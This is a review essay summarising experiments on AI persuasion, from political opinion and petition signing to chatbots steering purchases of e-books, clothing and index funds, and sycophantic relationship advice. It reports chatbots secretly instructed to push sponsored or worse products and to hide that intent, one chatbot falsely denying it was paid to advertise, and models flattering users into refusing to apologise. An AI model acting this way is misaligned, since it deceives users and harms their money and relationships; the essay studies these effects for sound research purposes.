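*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* compares AI with the best human persuaders the researchers could recruit. They ran a tournament with 1,154 members of the public and kept the top performers. They also hired professional canvassers, who had held a median of about 10,000 conversations each in their careers, and 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The people whom the humans and AI tried to persuade did not know which they were talking to.

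| Persuaders | Shift in opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Forty-three of the debaters spent two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. Afterwards they made more claims per conversation, but the improvement in their persuasiveness was too small to distinguish from chance.

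AI's advantage came from speed. A debater took about a minute and a half to write a 54-word reply, while the AI wrote 294 words almost at once. When the researchers limited the AI's replies to human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The advantage may therefore not extend to doorstep or phone conversations, where words can't be delivered that quickly.

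People were bad at spotting falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were wrong had almost no relation to whether listeners thought the persuader had made things up. Inaccurate claims were also as strongly associated as accurate ones with listeners feeling they had learned a lot. An open attempt to persuade can therefore do hidden harm, because someone may know that a chatbot is trying to win their vote and still not know which of its claims are false.

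### From opinions to actions

Opinions affect an election only if people act on them. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* reports experiments in which participants were asked to sign real petitions on causes such as nuclear disarmament. To sign, they had to go to a separate website and enter a name and email address. Conversations with AI raised the signing rate by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another.

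The conversations' effects on opinions were almost unrelated to their effects on whether people signed, with a correlation of 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and conversation type. Instructing the model to supply facts was among the best strategies for changing opinions, but it had the smallest effect on signing of the eight strategies tested, at 16.2 points. The strategy that combined all the others had the largest effect on signing, at 23.7 points.

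A likely reason is that the two effects occurred in different people. Opinions changed mainly among those who had not supported the cause, while signatures came mainly from those who already did. A campaign could therefore benefit from AI by getting sympathetic people to act, even if no one changed their mind. Most studies measure only opinions, so they would miss this effect.

AI also raised more money than professionals. In the last of the experiments with expert persuaders, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. A conversation with Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average gift by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for canvassers from a firm that used to raise funds for the charity. But the researchers provided the bonus, and signing a petition takes about a minute, so neither result shows that AI can get people to vote or to abandon a party they have long supported.

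### How much of the effect lasts

Hackenburg and colleagues questioned participants again after a month and found that 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained. In the US election experiment, about a third remained. Chen and colleagues' 2025 study found that 57% remained after five weeks, but the effect of a human video lasted just as well.

In the longest follow-up, in September 2026, researchers again contacted participants from the experiment that compared AI with experts, typically ten months after the conversation. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (margin of error 0.4 to 3.3), about 14% of its original size. The effect of the human persuaders was no longer detectable. In the donation experiment, neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new gift after about four and a half months.

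These figures suggest that most of the effect disappears within weeks and a small part hardly fades at all, although the one-month and ten-month figures come from different experiments. If the effect faded at a constant rate, with 40% surviving each month, only about 0.01% would be left after ten months, far below the ten-month figure. The lasting part also makes it less likely that participants had just told the researchers what they wanted to hear.

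An effect of two points ten months after a single conversation is modest. Repeated conversations could have a larger effect if the lasting part of each one adds up. No one has yet tested whether it does, or whether people stop responding after several conversations about the same candidate.

### What happens in real campaigns

The effects in field experiments on campaigning are far smaller than these. Kalla and Broockman, in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2018), combined 49 experiments in which campaigns contacted a random selection of voters. Their best estimate of the average effect on people's choice of candidate was zero. Contact long before election day sometimes changed minds, but the change had faded by the time people voted. Vargiu and Nai, who cite this work, put the realistic effect of political advertising at less than one percentage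 point. Even in surveys, Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020) found that advertisements had small effects, whatever the message, sender or audience. They tested the advertisements on 34,000 people during the 2016 US presidential campaign.

By contrast, a 200-word text moved opinions by about seven points in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues. Part of the difference comes from the subject, since views on policies are easier to change than the choice of a president. But a leaflet of the same length would probably have very little effect, because most people would throw it away. A paid participant reads to the end, hears no reply from the other side and gives an opinion a few minutes later. The conversations with AI had the same advantages.

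In their 2025 study, Chen and colleagues tried to include the cost of getting people to listen when estimating the cost of persuading a voter. They spent $199.74 on Facebook and Instagram advertisements that invited people to talk to a chatbot about politics, and got 55 conversations. With computing costs, that came to $3.68 per conversation. They assumed that each conversation would have the same long-run effect as in their survey, about five percentage points, which gave an estimate of $74 per persuaded voter. Offering people $1 to talk lowered the estimate to $53, and recruiting them through a survey company lowered it to $48, compared with $100 for video advertisements.

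This comparison makes AI look cheaper, but it counts 100% of the chatbots' survey effect and only 1% of the advertisements'. Chen and colleagues asked 12 experts how much of an advertisement's survey effect would survive in the real world. The median answer was 14%, and the lowest was 1%. The table shows both costs recalculated from the study's prices.

| Share of the survey effect that survives | Cost per persuaded voter, advertisement | Cost per persuaded voter, AI |
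|---|---|---|
| 1% | **$100** | $4,800 to $7,400 |
| 14% | $7 | $340 to $530 |
| 100% | $1 | **$48 to $74** |

The published comparison is between the two figures in bold. With the same discount for both, AI costs about 50 to 70 times as much as advertisements. AI may warrant a smaller discount, because people who choose to talk to a chatbot are attentive, while many people ignore advertisements. However, Chen and colleagues noticed that people who came through social media engaged less with the chatbot than paid participants did. Even with no discount for AI, chatbots would cost roughly seven to ten times as much as advertisements at the experts' median. If the newer models' lead over advertisements lasted, it would cut the cost of AI by about a third, which is too little to change the ranking.

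A "persuaded voter" in this calculation is someone who has come to support cheaper tuition for illegal immigrants, not necessarily someone who has changed their vote. Getting someone to switch presidential candidates probably costs more with either method.

Reach limits AI persuasion even more than cost does. When the researchers offered $1, 8,253 people saw the invitation and 73 (0.9%) wrote more than one message. *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* argues that research has focused too much on the effect per person and too little on how many people a message reaches.

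During the 2026 US midterms, some campaigns used text-message bots that could hold personalised conversations with thousands of voters at once, according to NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026). People in the industry disagreed about whether this would transform campaigning or only add to the texts that voters already find annoying. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* reports that campaigns use the technology to hear from more voters and only sometimes to persuade them. Neither report includes a controlled measurement of the effect on votes.

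### How large the political danger could be

The strongest argument that the experiments overstate AI's real effect is that few people respond to the invitation and the effect fades. Suppose a campaign shows the paid invitation to 130 million American adults. At a response rate of 0.9%, about 1.15 million would have a conversation. If one in 25 switched candidates, as in the US experiment, that would be 46,000 people. If a third of the effect remained after a month, about 15,000 would still be persuaded. Even this estimate is generous, because it ignores the other side's campaign and assumes that strangers on social media are as attentive as paid participants. Spread across the country, 15,000 votes would rarely decide an election, though they might if they were all in one closely divided state.

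The strongest argument that political persuasion is the larger danger is that AI may not need to recruit an audience. Hundreds of millions of people already talk to general-purpose assistants every week, sometimes about politics. If the persuasive effect stayed the same but all 130 million adults in the example had the conversation with an assistant they already used, 5.2 million would switch and about 1.7 million would still have switched a month later.

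Competition would offer little protection in this situation. Two campaigns with equally good chatbots may cancel each other out, but the researchers who tested AI against experts point out that the companies supplying the models can decide which positions the models argue for. Chen, Kalla and Le worry about outsiders gaining control of an assistant that people treat as an authority on elections.

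The 1.7 million figure is closer to an upper limit than a forecast, because it applies only if everyone has a full conversation with a model that is trying to change their vote. An assistant that did this openly to 130 million people would quickly cause a scandal. A company or intruder who wanted to avoid notice could only slightly slant the answers to questions that people had asked for their own reasons. These experiments did not measure the effect of such a slant, since the models were told to be as persuasive as they could.

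The most dangerous form of political persuasion would therefore work much like steering a kettle purchase. An assistant that people already consult would influence them in small amounts, without their noticing. The experiments most closely resemble open persuasion by campaign chatbots, which has large effects on people who listen, but so far very few people choose to.

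## Controlled experiments on AI steering of purchases and investments

Alongside the political experiments, a smaller group, all since 2024, had chatbots promote a product, such as a novel, an item of clothing or an index fund. These are the closest tests so far of the kettle recommendation. Most put goods or money at stake, so they record what people chose as well as what they thought.

### Sponsored e-books

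In January and February 2026, Salvi and colleagues asked 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books to pick one from a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle titles with an average price of $7.40. A fifth of the books each reader saw were sponsored, so someone choosing at random would pick a sponsored book 20% of the time.

One group used an ordinary search page with the sponsored books at the top. The other four talked to a chatbot that displayed five books at a time, with the sponsored one first. The chatbot ran on one of five leading models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. In one chat group, it described every book neutrally. In the other three, it was told to persuade readers to take the sponsored books. In one of these three, it was also told to hide this, and in another, readers got a warning in advance and saw "Sponsored" labels.

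| Condition | Chose a sponsored book | Score for identifying promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and hide its intent | 40.7% | 9.5% |

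The scores are low mainly because most readers noticed no bias. When the chatbot was told only to persuade, 22.3% of readers reported bias, compared with 14.6% when it was also told to hide its intent. Readers who noticed bias were usually right about which books the chatbot had favoured.

Replacing the search page with a neutral chatbot raised the rate at which people chose sponsored books by 4.4 points, which could be due to chance. Instructing the chatbot to persuade raised it by another 34.4 points. The two chat groups had the same screen, models and placement of sponsored books, so the instruction must explain the difference between them.

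The transcripts show that the models described sponsored and other books in almost the same way unless they were given the instruction. The instructed models wrote 67 more words about a sponsored book than about its rivals, and were much more likely to link it to the reader's stated tastes. They also added caveats and warnings about the rivals, or described them blandly in a line or two. Readers were most likely to choose a sponsored book in conversations where the models used these tactics more. This is only a correlation, because the models chose their tactics in response to each reader. Provably false claims were rare, so a ban on lying would leave nearly all of this steering in place.

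When the chatbot also had to hide its intent, the share of readers who chose a sponsored book fell by a third, and the models hid their intent largely by treating the other books more fairly. If readers who noticed the bias were as likely to give in to it as those who didn't, then compared with the neutral chatbot, the instruction to persuade changed the choices of about 27 in every 100 readers without their noticing. With the added instruction to hide its intent, the figure was about 12. A seller would therefore lose sales by hiding the pitch, so it would hide it only to avoid complaints or regulators. The smaller influence of the better-hidden version counts against the claim that everyday steering is dangerous because it is hidden.

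In *Splurging with Alexa*, Park, Han and Sela (2026) found that people chose more expensive upgrades more often with a voice assistant than in equivalent interactions on a screen. They suggest that listening to a rigid system takes up attention that people would otherwise give to the decision.

### What the steered readers lost

After choosing, each reader could keep the book or take $1 instead. Readers whom the chatbot had talked into books they didn't want should have taken the dollar more often. The share who kept their book ranged from 30.3% to 38.7% across the groups, with no statistically significant differences. People who had used a chatbot enjoyed the experience more than those who had searched, but were no more confident that the book suited them.

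This is good evidence against counting every redirected choice as a harm. Someone who would have liked either of two novels loses nothing when a chatbot steers them to one. But the sponsored books were chosen at random, and a real sponsor might pay to promote something overpriced or unpopular.

The test was also coarse. About two-thirds of readers preferred a dollar to a book that sells for several times as much, so most of the books were worth less than a dollar to the people who chose them. A $1 offer cannot detect a fall in value from 80 cents to 40. But if a typical reader would give up either book for a dollar, being steered from one to the other cost that reader less than a dollar.

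Persuasion may also have raised people's opinion of a book only until they read it. Salvi and colleagues did not check this, and doing so would have been difficult. After collecting the data, they found that they could not deliver the e-books, so they paid people the price of the book in cash.

The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and repeated the offer. The share of readers who kept their book fell by about five percentage points in each group with a persuasive chatbot, equal to roughly one in seven of those who had kept it the first time. It fell by 3.2 points with the neutral chatbot and hardly at all with the search page. Salvi and colleagues interpret this as a reaction against manipulation, though some readers may have realised that another book would have suited them better. The fall was just as large among readers who had seen the labels from the start, which suggests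 that they had learned little from them.

### Ordinary chatbots and a €15 budget

The loss is easier to see when people spend money they could have kept. The 265 shoppers in Zac and Gal's experiment bought an item of clothing on Amazon and kept whatever was left of their €15. Each shopper used ordinary search, ChatGPT, Gemini, or a version of ChatGPT instructed to steer shoppers towards more expensive products within the budget. The steering version raised average spending by more than €1, about 7% of the budget. When someone was looking for a black T-shirt, it suggested that a slightly more expensive one would last longer and might save money in the long run.

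People who used the ordinary chatbots also spent more than those who searched, although nobody had told these chatbots to sell anything. In *The price of advice*, Zac and Gal (2025) attribute the extra spending to subtle differences in wording and greater exposure to premium brands. They found no sign that it came from shoppers' previous experience, general trust or a belief that the products were better.

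This seems to conflict with the e-book experiment, in which a chatbot without a sales instruction had very little effect. A likely reason is that the e-book chatbots could recommend only books returned by a separate search tool, and Salvi and colleagues had picked the sponsored books at random. A tendency to recommend famous authors would therefore not have favoured the sponsored books. The clothing chatbots could recommend products from the whole market, so their tendency to recommend well-known brands affected what people paid. Removing the sales instruction from an assistant may therefore remove most of the steering towards a particular sponsor but leave a general tendency to recommend expensive products.

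The clothing experiment had only about 66 people in each group, so it could reliably detect only differences of around half a standard deviation or more. The ordinary chatbots had a smaller effect than the steering version, so a larger trial is needed more for that result. The measure of quality was also weak. Zac and Gal compared the products' Amazon ratings, which are bunched near the top of the scale, so two shirts with the same rating could differ in how long they last. People with the steering chatbot lost a little over €1 each on average if the more expensive clothes were no better, and less if they were slightly better.

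### Two index funds, one of them always worse

Books and clothes are partly a matter of taste, so a researcher can rarely say that someone chose wrongly. Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, designed a choice with a right answer. Investors had 100 units of experimental money in each of six periods and decided how much of it to put into an index fund every time. They then chose between two funds that tracked the same invented index:

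- Fund A took 2 units from each purchase and 9% of the final balance.
- Fund B took 6 units from each purchase and 3% of the final balance.

If someone invests *x* units each time, the final balance is proportional to (*x* − 2) × 0.91 with fund A and to (*x* − 6) × 0.97 with fund B. Fund A is better for investments of up to 66 units, and fund B is better from 67. The index affects both funds equally, so which fund is better doesn't depend on how the market moves or on the investor's attitude to risk.

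Without advice, only 63.7% of investors chose the better fund. Other investors could consult a chatbot based on GPT-5 mini, which had secret instructions to promote one fund. Of these investors, 87.2% chose the better fund when the chatbot promoted it, but only 34.4% did when it promoted the worse one, 29.3 points lower than without advice. Most investors sent just one message. The model was capable of giving good advice, since it picked the better fund 99% of the time when the researchers asked it to choose without telling it to promote either.

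Good judgment did not protect people much. Among those who invested 67 units or more, 87.7% chose the better fund without advice, but only 48.4% did when the chatbot promoted the worse one. Some of them may have chosen well by luck, because many people look for the lowest management fee, which gives the right answer for large investments. People who invested less were more likely to choose the wrong fund if they did this. Only 28.1% of them chose correctly without advice, compared with 74.4% when the chatbot promoted the better fund.

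In these figures, bad advice hurt users' choices slightly more than good advice helped them, so a chatbot that promoted the better fund roughly 55% of the time would leave the number of good choices unchanged. A chatbot that promoted it more often would help its users on balance, even if it misled many of them. The misled users would still be worse off than with an honest version of the same chatbot.

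Some evidence suggests that ordinary AI advice is well above that break-even point. *AI Financial Advice*, a working paper published in August 2026, asked a representative sample of people to write their own requests for advice on spending and investing, then simulated what would happen if people followed GPT-5.2's answers for life. They would hold more diversified share funds, reduce their shares as they aged and keep larger savings, all of which standard economic theory recommends. But a simulation cannot show whether anyone would follow the advice for decades.

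People can also lose money on advice that nobody has slanted. In two stock-forecasting experiments, *Overvaluing Algorithmic Advice* (Hanaki, Mao and colleagues, 2026) found that participants were willing to pay more for an algorithm's predictions than for those of experts or other participants. The algorithm's predictions were no better, and they earned participants less than they cost.

Human advisers on commission also steer people. Greubel and colleagues paid other participants £2.50 if they got an investor to choose a particular fund. When these amateurs promoted the worse fund, 48.8% of investors still chose the better one. When professional financial advisers promoted the worse fund, 38.4% did, about four points above the chatbots' average. That four-point difference could be due to chance, because only 200 investors talked to a professional. If AI replaces commissioned advisers, the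 additional harm per customer may therefore be much closer to four points than to 29. But AI can reach people who would never have spoken to an adviser.

Someone who invested all 100 units in the wrong fund lost only about 6 pence on average. Investors therefore had little reason to check the chatbot's advice, and the experiment cannot show whether they would have been more careful with a pension. The wrong fund reduced that person's balance by 2.2%, which would be £2,200 on a pension of £100,000. If the same 29.3-point shift occurred, the average loss would be about £645 per customer. However, people are not always careful with large sums. Greubel and colleagues cite several studies in which real investors bought funds with higher fees than essentially equivalent ones.

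### Noticing the pitch, and labels that announce it

*Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection* (Werner, Soraperra and colleagues, 2024) reports the earliest of these experiments, run in January 2024. In the UK, 528 people talked to a GPT-4 shopping assistant about two Haruki Murakami novels and then said which they would buy. The assistant favoured *Norwegian Wood* with half of them and *Kafka on the Shore* with the other half. When one participant said that *Norwegian Wood* sounded better, the assistant agreed that it was moving and then went back to praising *Kafka on the Shore*.

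The share of people who chose a given book differed by 36 percentage points between the two groups, whose assistants pushed opposite books. No group had a neutral assistant, but if both pushes were equally strong, each moved about 18% of people. The corresponding gap for the fund chatbot is 52.8 points. Neither figure is comparable with the 38.8-point rise for sponsored e-books, because that rise measures a push in one direction against ordinary search. The book purchase in the two-group experiment was also hypothetical, and Werner and colleagues had deliberately picked two books with the same author and similar prices and ratings, so few people had a strong preference to overcome.

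Despite the paper's title, most participants noticed the steering. Afterwards, 61% said that the assistant had tried to influence them, and nearly all of these knew which book it had favoured. It helped that participants were told in the instructions that the assistant was acting for a seller who preferred to sell certain books. The steering still worked on people who noticed it. It seemed to work somewhat better on those who did not, but the difference was not statistically reliable.

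The e-book experiment tested a formal warning and got a similar result. Labels and a warning reduced the share of readers choosing a sponsored book by 5.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. The data are compatible with anything from no effect to a reduction of about 12 points, so labels may still help, but even a 12-point reduction would have left nearly half of readers choosing a sponsored book. Salvi and colleagues suspect that people saw the label as a fact about the book and did not connect it with the chatbot's arguments. In some conversations, the model presented sponsorship as a sign of quality.

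Disclosing a conflict of interest did not help investors either. In one version of the fund experiment, the chatbot belonged to the investor's bank, and investors knew that another participant, playing the bank, might earn a bonus from their choice. The chatbot was just as persuasive. However, the investors did not know which fund would trigger the bonus or how large it was. None of these experiments tested a more specific disclosure, such as "your bank earns £2.50 if you choose fund A", which would be much easier to act on.

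In *GenAI Advertising*, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024) built a chatbot that worked advertisements into its answers to all kinds of requests, such as meal plans, stories and cover letters. They gave 179 people a version with no advertisements, unlabelled advertisements, or advertisements marked by a small "Sponsored" link in the corner of the reply. About half of the people who had the link did not notice it, and only four clicked on it.

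More people, about 18, asked the chatbot itself about the advertising or told it to stop. This suggests that an assistant should be able to explain its sponsorship truthfully when asked. One participant reported asking whether the chatbot was paid to advertise and being told no.

People who used the GPT-4o version of the chatbot rated it as more credible with unlabelled advertisements than with none, partly because they mistook the product links for sources. The advertising could also do harm without leading to a purchase. In a cover letter for a teacher, the chatbot added a passage about using the design program Canva to create classroom materials, which the participant considered inappropriate. Tang and colleagues measured what people noticed and thought but not whether they bought anything, and each group had only about 30 people.

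Disclosure worked much better in the search-engine experiments described earlier, where a detailed warning cut the effect of a biased ranking by about two-thirds. A possible explanation is that people who distrust a ranked list can scroll down to other results, while a persuasive chatbot has already given people reasons to reject the alternatives by the time they distrust it. This explanation is untested, and the two sets of experiments differ in many other ways.

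Labels do little to reduce the influence of commercial steering, which makes it hard to regulate. This supports part of the claim that everyday steering does more harm than political persuasion. It is also evidence against the idea that steering depends on secrecy, because people who knew about the steering were nearly as easy to influence. The political experiments found the same when a chatbot disclosed that it was an AI.

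### Prices, repeat customers and second opinions

In the four experiments that measured choices, the harm looks very different depending on whether one considers the size of the shift or the cost of a changed choice.

| Experiment | Effect of steering | Cost to the person |
|---|---|---|
| Salvi and colleagues | 38.8 points more people chose a sponsored book | Probably under $1 for a typical reader who switched |
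| Zac and Gal | Just over €1 more spent on average | Up to the extra amount spent |
| Greubel and colleagues | 29.3 points fewer people chose the better fund | About 6 pence for a full investment in the wrong fund |
| Werner and colleagues | 36 points between opposite pushes | None, because the purchase was hypothetical |

The shifts are many times larger than the two points assumed in the earlier arithmetic, but most of the losses are well below the $5 assumed there. None of the experiments varied the stakes, so they don't show whether people follow advice about a mortgage as readily as advice about a free e-book. Combining a 30-point shift from a laboratory with the cost of a bad mortgage would assume that they do, and would produce an enormous total.

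People also chose only once in each experiment. A shopper whose T-shirt falls apart may trust the assistant less next time, much as the film renters learned which prominent films were worth the money. But an assistant that gives good advice for months may build enough trust to make one bad recommendation very profitable. Salvi and colleagues consider both outcomes possible. With a product like an investment fund, customers learn slowly from experience because they rarely find out what the other fund would have paid.

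Participants also had little access to second opinions. Salvi and colleagues asked readers not to look up the books elsewhere, and the investors had only one adviser. Outside the laboratory, a reader can check reviews or ask a friend. *From Clicks to Conversations*, a report from the German market-research institute NIM, describes an experiment in which shoppers had both an ordinary online shop and a chat assistant. They kept browsing, filtering and comparing products, and used the assistant as an extra tool. Steering should be weaker for people who shop like this than for those who ask one question and buy the first thing on the list.

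## Controlled experiments on AI advice about health and relationships

Advice about a sore knee or a marriage has no price, so researchers can't measure a loss in money as they did with T-shirts and index funds. Most of the assistants they tested also had no instructions to promote anything. Their experiments bear on both reliance and steering, which are easy to confuse. *Reliance* is how readily people act on what an assistant tells them, while steering depends on whether the advice leans towards something other than the user's interest. Relying heavily on an assistant does little harm if its advice is good, and even biased advice has little effect if everyone ignores it.

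### Three in four say they followed the advice

The largest trial of whether people follow AI advice comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) had 2,302 people, broadly representative of UK adults, talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a health, work or relationship problem of their own. One in nine, chosen at random, talked about a hobby or interest instead. Two to three weeks later, 95% of participants came back and reported whether they had followed the chatbot's advice.

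Among people who had discussed a personal problem, 75.6% said they had followed the advice, compared with 59.5% of the hobby group. Most of the 75.6% figure therefore has little to do with personal problems. A lot of advice, such as trying a new board game, is easy to follow, and people may be inclined to say yes when a researcher asks.

The remaining gap of 16 points does not isolate the effect of the advice either, because the chatbot made fewer suggestions in the hobby conversations and that group had less to follow. Neither group shows what people would have done without any AI. Someone who already meant to see a physiotherapist and then went would count as having followed the chatbot's advice if it had recommended one. Measuring the effect on behaviour would require a third group of people who had the same kinds of problem but no conversation with the chatbot.

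All of these results are self-reported. Luettgau and colleagues acknowledge that participants may have misremembered or wanted to please the researchers. Participants who said they "followed" advice could also have done anything from going to bed early once to quitting a job. If such errors were about equally common in every group, they would distort the differences between groups less than they would distort the raw percentages.

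The clearest of those differences came from personalisation. The researchers randomly varied whether GPT-4o received instructions to emphasise safety, instructions to give concrete advice, and details about the participant. Only the details reliably changed how many people followed the advice, raising the share from 73.6% to 77.7%. That increase of 4.1 percentage points has a margin of error from just above zero to about eight points. The estimate is nearly three times the average effect at the US nudge units, though those units had records of what people actually did. The details were only demographics and questionnaire answers, so an assistant that remembers months of conversations might have a larger effect.

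This isn't evidence of steering, because advice based on someone's circumstances may have suited them better. People who received it reported slightly higher well-being at the follow-up than those who received generic advice.

The shopping experiments could not show whether people become more careful when more is at stake, but there is some correlational evidence here. An AI grader rated how consequential, hard to reverse and time-consuming the advice was. People followed high-stakes and low-stakes advice at about the same rate, more than 60% of the time. Among those who called their own problem very severe, 62% followed the advice. The evidence is limited because most participants brought fairly minor problems, and someone who asks a chatbot about leaving a job may already half want to leave. Still, these data do not support the idea that people discount AI advice when the consequences are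 serious.

People who had discussed a problem felt slightly worse straight afterwards than those who had discussed a hobby, but the difference had gone by the follow-up. About 6 to 8% of people in each group crossed the threshold for possible depression or anxiety on short questionnaires. Without the hobby group for comparison, the advice would have seemed to cause those cases.

Given this result, one conversation is unlikely to do much harm or good on average, at least compared with a chat about hobbies. The advice may still be useful in ways that a mood questionnaire would not measure. For example, someone may benefit from finally booking a blood test but be no happier three weeks later.

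Participants also had a filter that ordinary users lack. It caught potentially harmful replies and made GPT-4o write new ones. Without it, 22 people, just under 1%, would have received at least one potentially harmful reply. At that rate, 100 million such conversations would include nearly a million with such a reply. That total is very uncertain, because the professionals who rated examples for the filter often disagreed about what was harmful, and the filter may have missed some harmful replies. The most severe cases involve long use by people in distress and appear in chat records rather than in trials like this one.

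The trial shows that people relied on GPT-4o's advice, but it doesn't show steering, because the model was not pushing them towards anything in particular. An exploratory result hints at how reliance and steering could be connected, since people were more likely to follow advice when the model had flattered them more. Either flattery makes people more receptive to advice, or the people who attract flattery are also more likely to follow advice.

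### Taking the user's side in a quarrel

Flattery consistently favours whoever is asking. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured this in 11 models by counting how often they endorsed something the user had done or planned to do. Human advisers endorsed the user's action 39% of the time on 3,027 general questions about personal matters. The models sided with the poster in 51% of 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum in which people asked whether they were in the wrong and the community had decided that they were. The models also endorsed 47% of a set of statements about harmful acts, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto a document.

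The usual summary is that AI affirmed users 49% more often than humans did. That figure seems to be the average of two gaps in percentage points, 48 for the general questions and 51 for the Reddit posts. It can't be a relative increase, because the human rate for the Reddit posts was zero. If this reading is right, the models endorsed the user in about 87% of the general questions, more than twice the human rate.

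These rates leave out answers that took no clear side. For the general questions, a typical model took a clear side in only 885 of its 3,027 answers. The human answers came from popular Reddit comments and professional columnists, according to the preprint that Cheng, Lee and colleagues posted in 2025 under the same title. Strangers and columnists may be blunter than a friend would be. The models included GPT-4o and Llama 3, which are no longer the most capable, so current assistants may flatter more or less.

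Cheng and colleagues then tested how this flattery affects users. In the most realistic of three experiments, 800 people recalled a real conflict and discussed it with a chatbot for eight turns. Half got a version that endorsed users about as often as commercial models do, and half got one that disapproved of what they had done. On seven-point scales, people with the flattering version rated themselves about one point more in the right than the other group did. They were also half a point, or about 10%, less willing to apologise, change their behaviour or otherwise repair the relationship.

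The effects were larger in the other two experiments, in which 1,605 people imagined being in someone else's quarrel and read a single reply. Willingness to repair fell by 28% in one and 21% in the other. When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 75% apologised or admitted fault after a critical reply, compared with 50% after a flattering one.

Flattering replies mentioned the other person and their point of view less often. This may explain part of the effect, since people who hear only about their own hurt feelings have less reason to wonder what the other person is feeling.

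None of the experiments had a neutral group, so the results measure the difference between two assistants that pushed people in opposite directions, as with the shopping assistants that promoted different Murakami novels. If both assistants pushed equally hard, flattery alone would account for only about a quarter of a point of the drop in the live chats. But Cheng and colleagues found that people often took neutral replies as approval, so it is hard to say what an assistant with no influence would sound like.

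It is also unclear how often discouraging an apology does harm. In the imagined quarrels, Reddit users had judged the person to be in the wrong, so an apology was probably due. The live chats were about people's own conflicts, and according to the preprint, the researchers deliberately asked for ambiguous ones with fairly low stakes. Some of those participants were presumably right, and a critical chatbot could persuade a mistreated person to apologise needlessly. Nobody checked afterwards who apologised or how the relationships fared, so the experiments establish the direction of flattery's effect but not how much harm it does.

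When both sides of a quarrel consult an assistant, the harm to each person doesn't cancel out, whatever its size. If an assistant tells each of two brothers that he is in the right, both become less willing to try to make up first, and the quarrel lasts longer. Persuasion in opposite directions may cancel out in an election, so quarrels are one of the better examples for the claim about everyday advice.

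People were poor at noticing the flattery. Stanford's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* reports that participants rated the flattering and critical chatbots as equally objective. The models rarely told users they were right and tended to express approval in neutral, academic language. When one user had pretended to their girlfriend for two years that they were unemployed, a model replied that the behaviour seemed to come from "a genuine desire to understand the true dynamics of your relationship".

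In one of the experiments with imagined quarrels, the researchers told some people that the reply came from a person and others that it came from an AI. Those told it was from an AI trusted it less and thought it was worse, but it changed their judgment of the quarrel just as much.

### How approval ratings can train a model to flatter

In all three experiments, people rated the flattering replies 9 to 15% higher in quality. In the live chats, they also said they were 13% more likely to come back with a similar question after flattering replies. Cheng and colleagues attribute these results to people's pleasure in having their good opinion of themselves confirmed without being asked to change anything.

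This preference matters because companies train their models partly on users' approval. In a common method, a person picks the better of two replies to the same message. A second model learns from many such choices to score replies by how likely people are to pick them.

Suppose 55 out of 100 raters prefer a reply that tells the angry brother he is right, and 45 prefer one that asks how his brother might see it. In the standard mathematical model of such choices, the difference in score is the natural logarithm of the odds, ln(55/45), or about 0.2. If training runs its full course, it changes the odds of the flattering reply like this:

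*new odds = old odds × e^(difference in score / β)*

Here β is a setting that limits how far the assistant may move from its original behaviour. With β at 0.1, the odds of siding with the brother rise by a factor of about 7.4, so an assistant that used to side with him half the time would do so 88% of the time. The example shows how a slight preference among raters can become a strong tendency in the model, though real training is messier and has other goals, such as accuracy, that counteract flattery.

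This process results in steering even if nobody involved wants flattery. The raters picked the reply that seemed more helpful, and the company wanted an assistant that people would find helpful. Cheng and colleagues think this kind of training has probably already made models more flattering. They infer this from what users prefer and how models behave, but they did not test it by training a model on ratings.

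Reducing the flattery may be technically easy. According to Stanford, the researchers found that making a model begin its answer with the words "wait a minute" makes it more critical. The commercial problem is harder. A company that makes its assistant less agreeable may lose users to one that doesn't, so Cheng and colleagues doubt that the market will fix the problem. They want developers to train for longer-term outcomes as well as immediate satisfaction. Users might favour a different reply if they rated it a month after the quarrel instead of a minute after reading it. The researchers also want regulators to require tests for flattery before a model's release.

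### Five days of relationship advice

People who use an assistant every day may come to rely on it more. In Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues' *Tailored to you* (2026), a Google DeepMind study, 992 people talked to a chatbot about relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day on five consecutive days. The topics included setting boundaries and repairing a strained relationship. One group's chatbot had access to earlier conversations, another's had a profile of each person based on a long questionnaire, and a third group's had no information about them.

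In all three groups, people felt closer to the chatbot each day, found it more competent and useful, and became more willing to take its advice. Personalisation did not affect how close people felt to the chatbot or how competent they found it. Willingness to take advice rose only slightly from one day to the next, but by the fifth day it had risen by about a third of a standard deviation.

Akbulut and colleagues attribute these changes to repeated exposure. That is plausible, but everyone had five conversations, so the study didn't test it by random assignment. Participants may also have got used to the questions or guessed what the researchers expected. The analysis leaves out the roughly 10% who dropped out, and they may have liked the chatbot least.

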